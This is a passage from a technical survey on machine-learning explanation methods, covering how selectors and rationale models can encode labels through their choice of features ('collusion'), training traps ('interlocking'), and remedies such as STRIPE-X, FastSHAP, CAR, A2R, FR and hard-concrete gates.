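Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X's log score is a weak detector. An explanation can reach the best score only if the visible values predict the label as well as the full input does, and then the choice of features adds no information about the label. But the score is not a strong detector, because the encoding explanation in the second row scores higher than both of the non-encoding ones below it. Accuracy is a worse detector than the log score because it can't separate the first two rows, since a label predicted with 70% probability counts the same as one predicted with 90%. This also helps to explain why L2X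 and REAL-X looked so similar on the artificial data.

ROAR ("remove and retrain") and a related score, FRESH, fail even the weak standard. In Puli and colleagues' analysis, both are computed by hiding the selected features and measuring how well a newly trained model can predict the label from the rest. If the explainer selects only the coin that matters, the switch and the irrelevant coin remain, and together they carry no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets a perfect score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also shows theoretically that attributions carrying less information about the model can get better ROAR scores.

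The difference between weak and strong detection matters when a user limits the number of features. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature, it produced the encoding explanation on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation much like the coin example. They also built images from four patches, where a colour patch determines which of two animal pictures sets the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the relevant animal and hid the colour on every image.

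A penalty can have the same effect as a hard limit. In the coin example, showing the switch as well improves the log score by only 0.12, so REAL-X's objective is better when the switch is hidden if the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds 0.12. Jethani and colleagues used values between 0.05 and 0.1 on the artificial datasets where REAL-X always found the deciding feature.

Many features of text predict a label by themselves, so explanations can easily score well on EVAL-X. Hsia and colleagues took a classifier's prediction for a film review and highlighted the review's words most typical of that prediction, with no other access to the classifier. EVAL-X predicted the true label with 83.7% accuracy from ten such words and 92.5% from 100, which matched the classifier's own accuracy. These words do predict the label, but the EVAL-X score can't show that they were chosen to fit a prediction the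 classifier had already made.

STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a measure of encoding from EVAL-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}(e)=\text{EVAL-X}(e)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\big[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\big]$$

The term $I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)$ is the mutual information between the label and whether the explainer chose mask $v$, given the visible values. It is zero on average exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. To estimate it, a classifier is trained to guess whether the explainer would choose this mask, both from the visible values alone and with the label added. If the label improves the guess, the choice must carry information about the label.

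With $\alpha=20$, the value used throughout, the score of the encoding explanation in the coin example drops from −0.44 to −2.48. Knowing only that both labels are equally likely scores −0.69, and no explanation free of encoding can score below that. In the image experiment, showing only the relevant animal scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same patch. On STRIPE-X the order was reversed, with −0.87 for the animal and −0.61 for the fixed patch. STRIPE-X also flagged the Llama 3 explanations that hid the sentence about reversing the adjectives. They scored −2.78, although their EVAL-X score of −0.50 looked acceptable.

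The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector shows that a large enough $\alpha$ exists for any given pair of explanations, but it does not provide a single $\alpha$ that works for all pairs. Slight encoding can therefore go undetected when $\alpha$ is 20. A larger $\alpha$ also magnifies errors in the estimate, which can lead STRIPE-X to reject explanations that do not encode. STRIPE-X also depends on two trained networks instead of one.

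### Explainers trained against a frozen model

FastSHAP avoids the selector's incentive altogether. Let $v_x(s)$ be the target model's output for input $x$ when only the features in $s$ are present, and let $a_i(x)$ be the explainer's score for feature $i$. FastSHAP minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\Big(v_x(s)-v_x(\mathbf{0})-\sum_i s_i\,a_i(x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{0}$ is the empty set of features. The scores must also add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none. In words, the scores of the features in a subset should sum to the change in output that the subset causes. For the loan applicant with income 5 and debts 3, if removal means setting an input to zero, the scores 5, −3 and 0 fit every subset exactly. A score of 4 for income would leave an error of 1 on the subset that contains income alone.

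Because the explainer doesn't choose the subsets, it can't use them to encode a message. Each input also has a single best set of scores, so the explainer can't encode a message in the scores without raising the loss.

To get outputs for incomplete inputs, FastSHAP by default uses a *surrogate*, a network trained on randomly masked inputs to match the target model's outputs and then held fixed. Jethani and colleagues note that the scores then reflect the information a feature provides rather than its role in the target model's computation. For example, the loan applicant's postcode can receive credit if the surrogate can partly infer a hidden income from it.

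Shortening the output can also bring encoding back. In the noise-free coin example, when the coins show 1 and 0 and the switch points to the first, the exact Shapley values for the prediction "1" are 0.375 for the first coin, −0.125 for the second and 0.25 for the switch. The full list shows that the switch matters. But for every combination of coins and switch, the top feature is the coin that the switch points to, so reporting only that feature gives the encoding explanation again.

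Once trained, FastSHAP is much faster than KernelSHAP, the standard sampling method. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to come as close to the true Shapley values as FastSHAP did in one pass. Explaining 1,000 small photographs took KernelSHAP about 454 minutes and FastSHAP about two seconds, after 694 minutes of training. Even counting training, FastSHAP therefore takes less total time for more than roughly 1,500 images.

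The guarantee of exact Shapley values holds only at the global optimum, with enough data and a sufficiently expressive explainer. Freezing the model prevents it and the explainer from adapting to each other, but estimation error remains and can be large on particular inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shows a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. A compute-intensive reference method gave weight to the words "not amazing", but the amortized explainer missed them and highlighted "Better than" instead.

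Their remedy is to identify such inputs and spend more computation on them. One way is to train several explainers from different random starting points and measure how much their scores disagree. This can't reveal an error that they all share. The other way is to train a network to predict the explainer's squared error, using sampled Shapley estimates in place of the true values. The user decides what fraction of inputs should keep the cheap scores. For the rest, the method computes a new sampled estimate and combines it with the amortized scores:

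$$h\cdot\text{amortized scores}+(1-h)\cdot\text{sampled scores}$$

The weight $h$ depends on how uncertain the explainer is, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues fit it to minimise squared error. For the restaurant review, the combination reduced the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.07. This kind of repair is possible because the model is frozen, so the correct scores for an input don't depend on the explainer, and anyone with enough compute can approximate them.

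Recent work keeps the target of the explanation fixed in similar ways. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an explainer for text classifiers that learns from Shapley estimates computed in advance, so its accuracy depends on theirs. *GRAIL* (2026) uses the FastSHAP objective to speed up a slow, exact attribution method for time series. Its fast network was convolutional, so it applied the same operation at every time step and could not account for position. The network learned only the average of its targets until its developers added position as an input. This failure was easy to see, and it happened because the explainer was too weak.

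*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains language models to describe in sentences, rather than numerical scores, what happens to an output when someone removes part of the input or alters an internal activation. Researchers can check these descriptions by experimenting on the model. In the input-removal tests, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to describe their own behaviour and the other model's. The results gave evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, even though Llama was the weaker explainer overall.

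## Collusion and interlocking in text rationales

Before selectors like L2X, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used a similar design for text classification. One network picks a few words from a text, called a *rationale*, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers who built on this design found private codes like those of L2X. They also found that the two networks can get stuck on a poor choice of words because neither can improve alone.

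### Picking words, then classifying

The selector and the predictor together form the classifier, and the rationale is meant to explain that classifier's prediction, not the prediction of a separate target model. The design's main attraction is that the predictor receives only the selected words. But the selector takes the whole text as input, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words are selected.

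For each text $x$, the selector draws a mask $z$, where $z_t$ is 1 if it keeps word $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The two networks then minimise the average of

$$\lVert \hat y(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction from the kept words and $y$ is the correct rating. The second term charges for every kept word. The third charges for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. To train the selector, Lei and colleagues used the trial-and-error gradient that INVASE later adopted.

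"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" tested its method on about 1.5 million reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where people rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste. For about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence described. When the method predicted the appearance rating, it kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences about appearance. When it predicted the palate rating, 80% of the words it kept came from sentences about palate. An attention model, which weights words instead of deleting them, reached 81% for appearance and 65% for palate.

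Most later papers compare rationales with human markings using the F1 score. It combines the share of selected words that people also marked with the share of marked words that the selector found, and 100 is a perfect match. F1 measures agreement with people, so the score alone can't establish whether a classifier uses a code.

### A comma for one class, a full stop for the other

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple code in which the selector works out the class from the full text, then keeps a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other. Nearly every review contains both marks, so the selector can almost always select either one, and the predictor only has to learn which mark means which class.

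This is *collusion*, which the rationale literature calls degeneration. The loss favours it because selecting a comma in mid-review adds $\lambda_1+2\lambda_2$, while selecting a five-word phrase that supports the label adds $5\lambda_1+2\lambda_2$ and predicts the label no better. The penalty for broken phrases doesn't prevent this, because a single token is already unbroken.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, looked for collusion in the method of Lei and colleagues. They extracted the sentences about appearance from the beer reviews and labelled each extract positive or negative. They also penalised rationales with more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. On held-out reviews, the rationale method was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full extract. The rationale method tended to select colour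 words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of the extracts begin with the colour, so the selector could have divided the colour words into two groups and used one group for each label.

Yu and colleagues (2019) inferred this code from the selected words and did not test for it directly. A code that worked on new reviews would have kept accuracy near 82.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a code that fitted the training reviews but failed to generalise. However, a selector stuck on the opening words could have produced much the same result.

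Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They built a selector that receives an extra input, the label that a separate classifier predicts from the full text. Such a selector hardly has to work anything out before it can send a code. They limited rationales to about eight words and measured how well one network could predict the label from the selected words, and another from the words left over:

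| How the words were selected | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Method of Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector with the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Same, with a complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The full text gave 87.1% accuracy. The selector with the predicted label lost almost no accuracy with eight words, yet removing those words did less damage than removing random ones. If the words themselves had carried that much evidence, removing them should have done more damage, so the selector's choice of words probably conveyed the label. The last row adds a remedy, discussed below.

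### How both networks can get stuck

*Interlocking* occurs when the selector and predictor both make poor choices and neither can do better unless the other changes. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a text of two sentences, only one of which the selector may keep. The first sentence predicts the label better than the second.

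Suppose the selector happens to start by picking the second sentence. The predictor then trains only on second sentences and never learns to read first ones. If the selector now tries the first sentence, the predictor handles it badly and the loss goes up, so training pushes the selector back. The predictor, meanwhile, has no reason to learn about sentences it never receives. Yu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with made-up losses, where lower is better:

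| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome has a loss of 1. If both networks have settled on sentence 2, the loss is 2, and it rises to 10 if only the selector switches or to 20 if only the predictor does. In game theory, the state where both use sentence 2 is called a Nash equilibrium because no player can improve the result by acting alone.

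The same numbers show what happens when the selector changes gradually. Let $p$ be the probability that it picks sentence 1. A predictor fitted to sentence 1 has an average loss of $p+20(1-p)=20-19p$, and one fitted to sentence 2 has $10p+2(1-p)=2+8p$. If the better of these two predictors is always in use, the selector's loss is

$$\mathcal L^*(p)=\min\{\,20-19p,\;\;2+8p\,\}$$

This is 2 at $p=0$, rises to about 7.3 at $p=2/3$, and falls to 1 at $p=1$. A selector that starts with $p$ below $2/3$ and moves downhill ends up always picking the worse sentence.

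A curve that bulges upwards like this is *concave*. Yu and colleagues (2021) prove that the selector's loss is always concave if the predictor adapts fully to each selector. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is the average of its losses on the possible selections, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it changes linearly with those probabilities. Each predictor therefore gives a straight line. A fully adapting predictor always achieves the lowest line at each point, and the lowest points of several straight lines form a concave curve. This means that one predictor serving a mixture of selections does no better, on average, than separate predictors that each specialise in one. Mixtures therefore have a higher loss, and training tends to move towards a selector that always makes the same choice, which may be the wrong one.

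To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review before joint training began. That sentence usually describes the beer's appearance, but the task was to predict the palate rating. After 20 passes of this early training, the method of Lei and colleagues selected the first sentence in every test review. Its F1 was 0.6, and its accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 83.8% without the early training. The method also selected the first sentence in every review when that sentence began with a punctuation mark that agreed with the label 75% of the time, even though the real evidence was more reliable.

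Milder signs appeared in ordinary training. For the first seven passes over the data, the palate and aroma models selected sentences about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews.

Collusion gives a bad explanation a good score, whereas interlocking traps training in a poor solution. Comparing the two networks' accuracy with that of a full-text classifier can therefore reveal interlocking but not successful collusion. Better optimisation should help the networks escape interlocking, but it may also help them find a code for colluding.

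### Changing what the selector gains

Yu and colleagues (2019) respond to collusion by adding a third network, the *complement predictor*, which learns to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. If the selector keeps only a comma, all the real evidence remains outside the rationale and the complement predictor does well. The selector then pays a penalty of

$$\max\{0,\;L_{\text{selected}}-L_{\text{rest}}+h\}$$

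where the two $L$ terms are the prediction losses from the selected words and from the rest. The penalty disappears only when the rest predicts worse by at least the margin $h$. In the test with colour words, this raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.4%, and for one review the rationale changed from "dark-brown/black color" to "huge tan" and "thick lacing". In the table above, it reduced the accuracy from the remaining words from 85.8% to 73.6%.

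However, a selector can avoid the complement predictor's penalty and still use a code. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the selector keeps the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. If the selector also adds all the real evidence to the rationale, it avoids the penalty, but the predictor can still ignore that evidence and check only how many of the opening words are included. Zheng and colleagues point out that the extra words help disguise the code because they make the rationale look more reasonable.

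Chang and colleagues instead add an opponent, in a method called CAR. Each class has two selectors and a discriminator, a network that judges where a rationale came from. For the positive class, one selector receives positive reviews and the other, the counterfactual selector, receives negative ones. Training rewards each selector when the discriminator judges that its rationale came from a positive review. A full stop no longer works as a signal for "positive", because the counterfactual selector can find one in a negative review too. The first selector does better by choosing words that are hard to find in negative reviews.

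Suppose "delicious" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the first selector keeps the word whenever it occurs, the opponent can keep it in at most 5% of negative reviews, so the word remains good evidence of a positive review. Chang and colleagues prove that the opponent's best strategy is to match the first selector's frequencies as far as the available words allow. They treat a text as an unordered collection of words that occur independently within each class, so their proof doesn't cover codes that depend on word order or combinations of words.

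With about 10% of the words selected, CAR had a higher F1 than the method of Lei and colleagues on appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but a much lower one on aroma (40.1 against 57.3). Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the marked passages about aroma often mix praise and criticism, while CAR looks for evidence on one side at a time.

### Changing how the two networks learn

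Yu and colleagues (2021) propose A2R to address interlocking. It adds a second predictor that reads the whole text with a weight on each part. The selector's scores set these weights and also determine which parts the ordinary predictor receives. If the selector scores the wrong sentence highest, the second predictor still receives the right one at a low weight, so training can raise that weight if doing so improves the prediction.

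Under certain assumptions, the loss of this weighted predictor is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. But the weights that minimize the loss may favor the worse sentence, since the predictor can use information from both. A2R therefore trains the selector on the weighted predictor's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. After training, it discards the weighted predictor, so the final prediction again depends only on the selected words.

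On the palate task with 10 passes of misleading early training, A2R reached an F1 of 45.5, compared with 5.5 for the older method. With 20 passes, both scored 0.6. Removing the disagreement penalty did not help, although in theory it should have freed the weighted predictor from interlocking. Yu and colleagues (2021) suspect that the early training had left the predictor with gradients too small to learn from. Without misleading training, A2R improved F1 from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 on aroma, and made almost no difference on appearance.

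A2R offers less protection against collusion. The weights come from a network that takes the full text as input, so they can encode the label for the second predictor just as a mask can.

*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the selector and predictor share most of their parameters. A single encoder turns text into vectors, which one small linear layer uses to choose words and another uses to predict the label. In the older design, a predictor that receives only meaningless words can adapt to them completely. The shared encoder also has to process full reviews to choose the words, which limits how far it can adapt to a few commas. Liu and colleagues (2022) also found that the older method gave its best rationales when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. With a shared encoder, most of the parameters learn at a single rate.

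They tested FR by planting a code in the selector before joint training. On the palate task, they trained the selector to keep a review's first token (a word or punctuation mark) for one class and drop it for the other, stopping once this choice matched the label in a set share of reviews. The predictor then started joint training from random weights, so it could learn the code or ignore it.

| Minimum accuracy of the planted code | Older method: accuracy | Older method: F1 | FR: accuracy | FR: F1 |
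|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| 65% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| 70% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| 75% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

In the last row, the older method had its highest accuracy and its worst rationales. The planted code alone had matched 75.5% of the labels, so joint training must have refined it or found other cues. Some of those cues may have been legitimate, because a review's praise for a beer's smell also helps to predict its palate rating. But anyone who chose between the two methods by accuracy would have preferred the one whose rationales hardly overlapped with the human markings. The code affected FR much less, though its F1 was still below the 67.0 it reached on this task without a planted code.

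FR also recovered from the misleading early training that A2R had failed to overcome, with an F1 of 52.9 after 20 passes. The comparison is a little uneven because the other methods' scores came from the 2021 experiments, which selected whole sentences, while FR selects individual tokens.

Liu and colleagues (2022) also offer a proof that, at the optimum, FR's predictor gives the same output for every rationale made up of uninformative tokens, so a comma and a full stop could no longer stand for different classes. They acknowledge that the proof assumes idealised models that fit the data perfectly. Another doubtful step is to conclude from two equal predictions that the selector must have kept the same words. Different selections can lead to the same prediction, as they do in any code with more than one symbol per class.

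### Correlations that selection creates

A classifier can learn a misleading clue if the clue correlates with the label in the data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a selector can create such clues even when the data contain none.

Suppose half of all reviews are positive and every review contains a full stop. Seeing one then reveals nothing, and the chance of a positive label stays at 50%. Now let the selector keep the full stop in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. Among the rationales that contain a full stop, 80% now have a positive label. The predictor trains on these rationales, so for its purposes the correlation is real. In symbols, a pattern $t$ can satisfy

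$$P(Y=1\mid t)=P(Y=1)\quad\text{but}\quad P(Y=1\mid Z=t,\,g)>P(Y=1)$$

where $Z$ is the rationale and $g$ is the selector. Earlier work on rationales had overlooked the dependence on $g$, which is the same gap as in L2X's mutual-information argument. Joint training can then strengthen the correlation, just as it can build up a pixel code.

Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector whose only objective was to keep about 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these essentially random fragments still classified about 95% of the training reviews correctly. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right from the same fragments, so they contained little ordinary sentiment.

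The 95% result did not hold for new reviews, which suggests that the predictor had largely memorised its training fragments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a shared code, but it shows that a predictor can reward almost any selection during training, which is enough to start either collusion or interlocking.

Their remedy adds an *attacker*, a second selector trained to pick words from each review that make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select the full stop from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to give each class a probability of 50% on whatever the attacker selects, which removes the reward for using that symbol.

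The attacker could also select genuine praise, which many negative reviews contain. The predictor would then learn to give less weight to honest evidence as well. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the predictor would still lean towards a positive label when given praise. If a phrase of praise comes equally often from the selector in positive reviews (target 1) and from the attacker in negative ones (target 0.5), its average target is 0.75. If praise is more common in positive reviews, as expected, the average is higher.

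Adding the attacker to the method of Lei and colleagues improved F1 in all nine combinations of beer aspect and rationale length, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. It also improved FR in all nine, by up to 6.9 points, which suggests that FR's shared encoder had not removed every such correlation. Each text result came from one random seed, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Attacks on Lei and colleagues' method succeeded at a high rate without the defence and about half the time with it. The high rate doesn't prove that the predictor had learned a code, because genuine praise in a negative review can also make an attack succeed.

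Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, disrupt codes more directly by replacing some of the less important words in each rationale with random words during training. The selector can't reliably use a comma as a signal, for example, if the comma may be replaced before it reaches the predictor. They found that powerful selectors usually gave less convincing rationales without this noise but worked well with it. They tested on film reviews and other tasks because BeerAdvocate had asked for its dataset to be withdrawn. Most of the results for the other remedies come from that dataset, which has human annotations for only about 1,000 reviews.

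### Codes made of real evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a select-then-predict design cannot guarantee a faithful rationale if the selector is trained on the same task as the predictor. Although selection is meant to come before prediction, the selector may decide on an answer first and then choose words that lead the predictor to it.

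To see how much masks reveal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a network to guess a classifier's decision from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For the method of Lei and colleagues on film reviews, the guesses were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a method that trains the selector and predictor separately, they were right 54% of the time. These results do not show that the predictor used the positions, because the evidence may appear in different places in positive and negative reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing in the training prevents the predictor from using the positions.

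They also describe a failure that can occur without odd symbols. A film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose "Iran" occurs mostly in negative reviews in the training data. The selector could classify the review as negative because of that word but pass "disappointed" to the predictor, since it looks like a plausible reason. The predictor then wrongly answers "negative" too. The mistake seems to come from "disappointed", and the reader never learns that "Iran" determined the answer.

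Zheng and colleagues make the same point with a selector that first classifies the text, then keeps the three most positive or three most negative words to match its classification. The remedies above do little against this selector. Noise leaves the important words intact, and a counterfactual opponent will often fail to find equally positive words in a negative review. The complement predictor might force the selector to include more of the evidence, but the hidden classifier would still determine whether it shows positive or negative words. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a decision only if people also understand how the selector chose it. In a small study, they showed graduate students pairs of nearly identical sentences and asked which rationale belonged to which sentence. The students got 45 of 80 right, close to chance.

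Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor classifies the full text first. The selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same answer, and a final step checks that they do. Jacovi and Goldberg also train the predictor on randomly highlighted text, much as EVAL-X trains on random masks, so that it can handle partial inputs. The rationale can't carry a code that causes the decision, because the decision comes first. The drawback is that words outside the rationale may also have influenced the decision, even though the selected words are enough to reproduce it.

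## Learned gates and masks inside a network

Selectors and rationale models choose which pixels or words reach a predictor. Many networks contain a similar device called a *gate*, a learned number that multiplies a feature or an internal activation. Training produces gates without extra computation, but they can be misleading as importance scores because a later layer can amplify a part that a gate has weakened. A mask that switches parts fully off prevents this, but the search for a good mask can itself enable a network to perform a task that its weights never learned.

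### A later layer can undo a gate

Suppose a gate $a$ multiplies a feature $z$, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight $w$. Then

$$w\,(a\,z)=(w\,a)\,z$$

Only the product $wa$ of the weight $w$ and the gate $a$ affects the output. Halving the gate and doubling the weight leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so training for accuracy does not determine the gate's size.

For example, suppose two features have gates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the weights that follow are 1 and 18. The products are 0.9 and 1.8. If both features vary over the same range, the second has twice the influence of the first, although its gate is one-ninth as large.

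These two gates already add up to 1, so requiring gates to sum to a fixed total doesn't solve the problem. A penalty on the size of the gates can make it worse, because the optimizer can divide a gate by ten and multiply the weight it multiplies by ten, which removes 90% of that gate's penalty without changing any output.

A fixed weight can exactly cancel a gate's scaling only if the gate has the same value for every input and the next step is linear. If the gate varies between inputs, the weight can compensate for its typical size but not for the variation. That variation can also carry information about other features, much as a selector's mask can encode the answer.

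### Gates compared with retraining

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, compared gates with a direct measure of importance. They used a standard model of interacting groups of neurons to simulate EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They then trained a network to infer four of the model's parameters from each recording.

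The network received seven summary statistics from each of five electrodes. A small gating network took the seven statistics, averaged across electrodes, as input and gave each one a weight between 0 and 1. In one version, a sigmoid set each weight independently. In the other, a softmax made the seven weights add up to 1. Each version of the gate trained with the rest of the network on the same objective.

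Deshmukh and colleagues measured a feature's importance directly by removing it, retraining everything from scratch, and recording the drop in R², which measures how well the inferred parameters match the true ones (1 is a perfect match). They repeated this for nine random seeds. They calculated the feature's importance according to the gate by multiplying the gate weight by the absolute value of the standardised feature and averaging the result.

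| Feature | Drop in R² when removed | Rank by removal | Rank by sigmoid gate | Rank by softmax gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Removing total signal power did five times as much damage as removing any other feature, yet one gate ranked it last and the other second to last. The Spearman correlation between the gates' rankings and the removal test's (1 if identical, −1 if reversed) averaged about −0.61 for the sigmoid gate and −0.56 for the softmax gate, and it was negative for all nine seeds. The two gates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, so their rankings weren't just noise.

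Accuracy gave little warning. R² was 0.791 without a gate, 0.792 with the sigmoid gate and 0.761 with the softmax gate.

Some of the disagreement arose because the gate's score included the size of the feature. With the raw gate weights alone, the correlations weakened to −0.30 and −0.21. They also weakened, to −0.30 and −0.33, when Deshmukh and colleagues left out both total signal power and dominant frequency. The gates were poor measures of importance in every version of the comparison, but how strongly they reversed the true order depends on how they are scored.

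Deshmukh and colleagues say they have not established what the gates tracked instead. They mention rescaling by later layers as a general reason for doubt, but their experiment doesn't isolate it as the cause. They used only simulated recordings, so the result may not carry over to real ones.

The removal test also has a limit. It measures how much performance drops when a new network is trained without one feature but with the other six. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both reflect how fast the signal oscillates, so a retrained network may be able to use one in place of the other. A small drop then shows that a feature is replaceable, but the gated network may still have relied on it. This could explain why removing the two features with the highest gates reduced performance so little. It can't explain the low gates on total signal power, which no combination of the other features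 could replace.

All 90 training runs took about five hours on a laptop's graphics processor. Retraining a large language model once for each of its parts would take far too much compute, so researchers usually mask parts of the trained model instead.

### Gates that reach exactly zero

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained masks over the individual weights of a frozen network. They point out that fractional masks could rescale the weights and so change the function the network computes. Their masks therefore only keep or remove each weight.

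An on-or-off choice gives the optimizer no gradient, the same problem that L2X solved with a softened draw. A common solution for gates is the *hard concrete* distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, introduced. To draw a gate value $z$, a program takes a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha\Big)\right),\qquad z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\big)$$

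The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\log\alpha$, which makes the gate more or less likely to be open, while the temperature $\beta$ controls how often the value lands near 0 or 1. The second formula stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it, so values below 0 become exactly 0 and values above 1 become exactly 1.

With $\log\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.5$, a draw of $u=0.1$ gives a gate of 0, $u=0.3$ gives 0.09, $u=0.5$ gives 0.5 and $u=0.9$ gives 1. About 23% of draws give a gate of exactly 0 and another 23% give exactly 1. The rest give a gate between 0 and 1, which changes with small changes in $\log\alpha$, so the optimizer gets a gradient.

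The penalty is the expected number of gates that aren't zero. For a single gate, the probability of this is

$$P(z\neq 0)=\sigma(\log\alpha+2.4\,\beta)$$

A later weight can compensate for a small gate, but it can't restore a part whose gate is zero. This removes much of the incentive to shrink a gate and enlarge the weight after it.

Louizos and colleagues trained the gates and the weights together to make networks smaller and faster. Researchers who use gates for interpretability usually freeze the weights. *Subnetwork probing*, the method of *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), puts hard concrete gates on a pretrained language encoder and searches for a subset of its weights that performs a chosen task. A small classifier on top of the encoder trains at the same time, so part of the system can still adapt to the mask. A later version, in *Analyzing the Inner Workings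 of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), rounds every gate to 0 or 1 after training, so the final mask cannot rely on fractional values.

Csordás and colleagues also tested the weights outside the mask. They trained a network to add two separate pairs of numbers, froze it, and learned a mask for each pair. The mask for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% on the second. They then inverted the mask, removing only the weights it had kept. In a feedforward network, accuracy fell to 20% on the first pair but stayed at 94% on the second. In a recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%.

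This is stronger evidence than accuracy under the mask alone. The selected weights were enough for the first sum, and the network could hardly do that sum without them. As Csordás and colleagues note, inverting a mask gives such a clear result only when the two functions use entirely separate weights.

### DiffMask and the cost of a free search

DiffMask, the method of De Cao and colleagues, uses hard concrete gates on the inputs or hidden states of a frozen model. For input words, the classifier at each layer votes on whether to keep a word, and one vote to drop it is enough. With $m$ as the margin allowed on the output, the objective is

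$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\phi,b}\;\sum_x\Big[\lVert z\rVert_0+\lambda\big(D[y\,\Vert\,\hat y]-m\big)\Big]$$

Here $b$ is the learned filler vector and $\hat y$ is the output on the masked input. The weight $\lambda$ grows while the output is outside the margin and shrinks once it is inside, so the user chooses how much error to tolerate instead of guessing a penalty. After training, a word's score is the probability that its gate is nonzero. De Cao and colleagues count every nonzero gate as open because even a small value lets information through.

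De Cao and colleagues tested DiffMask on a model that decides whether a sequence contains more of one given digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s. The model's hidden states had only two dimensions, so they could plot them and see that the first layer separated the digits in the question from the others. The second layer then had to count those digits. When the question is about 8s and 1s, the correct explanation at that point gives equal credit to every 8 and every 1.

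An exact search for the smallest sufficient input instead kept a single 8, because a sequence with one 8 and no 1s gets the same answer. This is the hindsight bias described earlier. De Cao and colleagues measured how far each method's attributions to the hidden states diverged, on average, from the correct ones. The divergence was 0.00 for DiffMask, 0.27 for exact search, and 0.18 to 0.27 for three other methods. The task is tiny, but it has a known correct answer, which few tests of explanation methods have.

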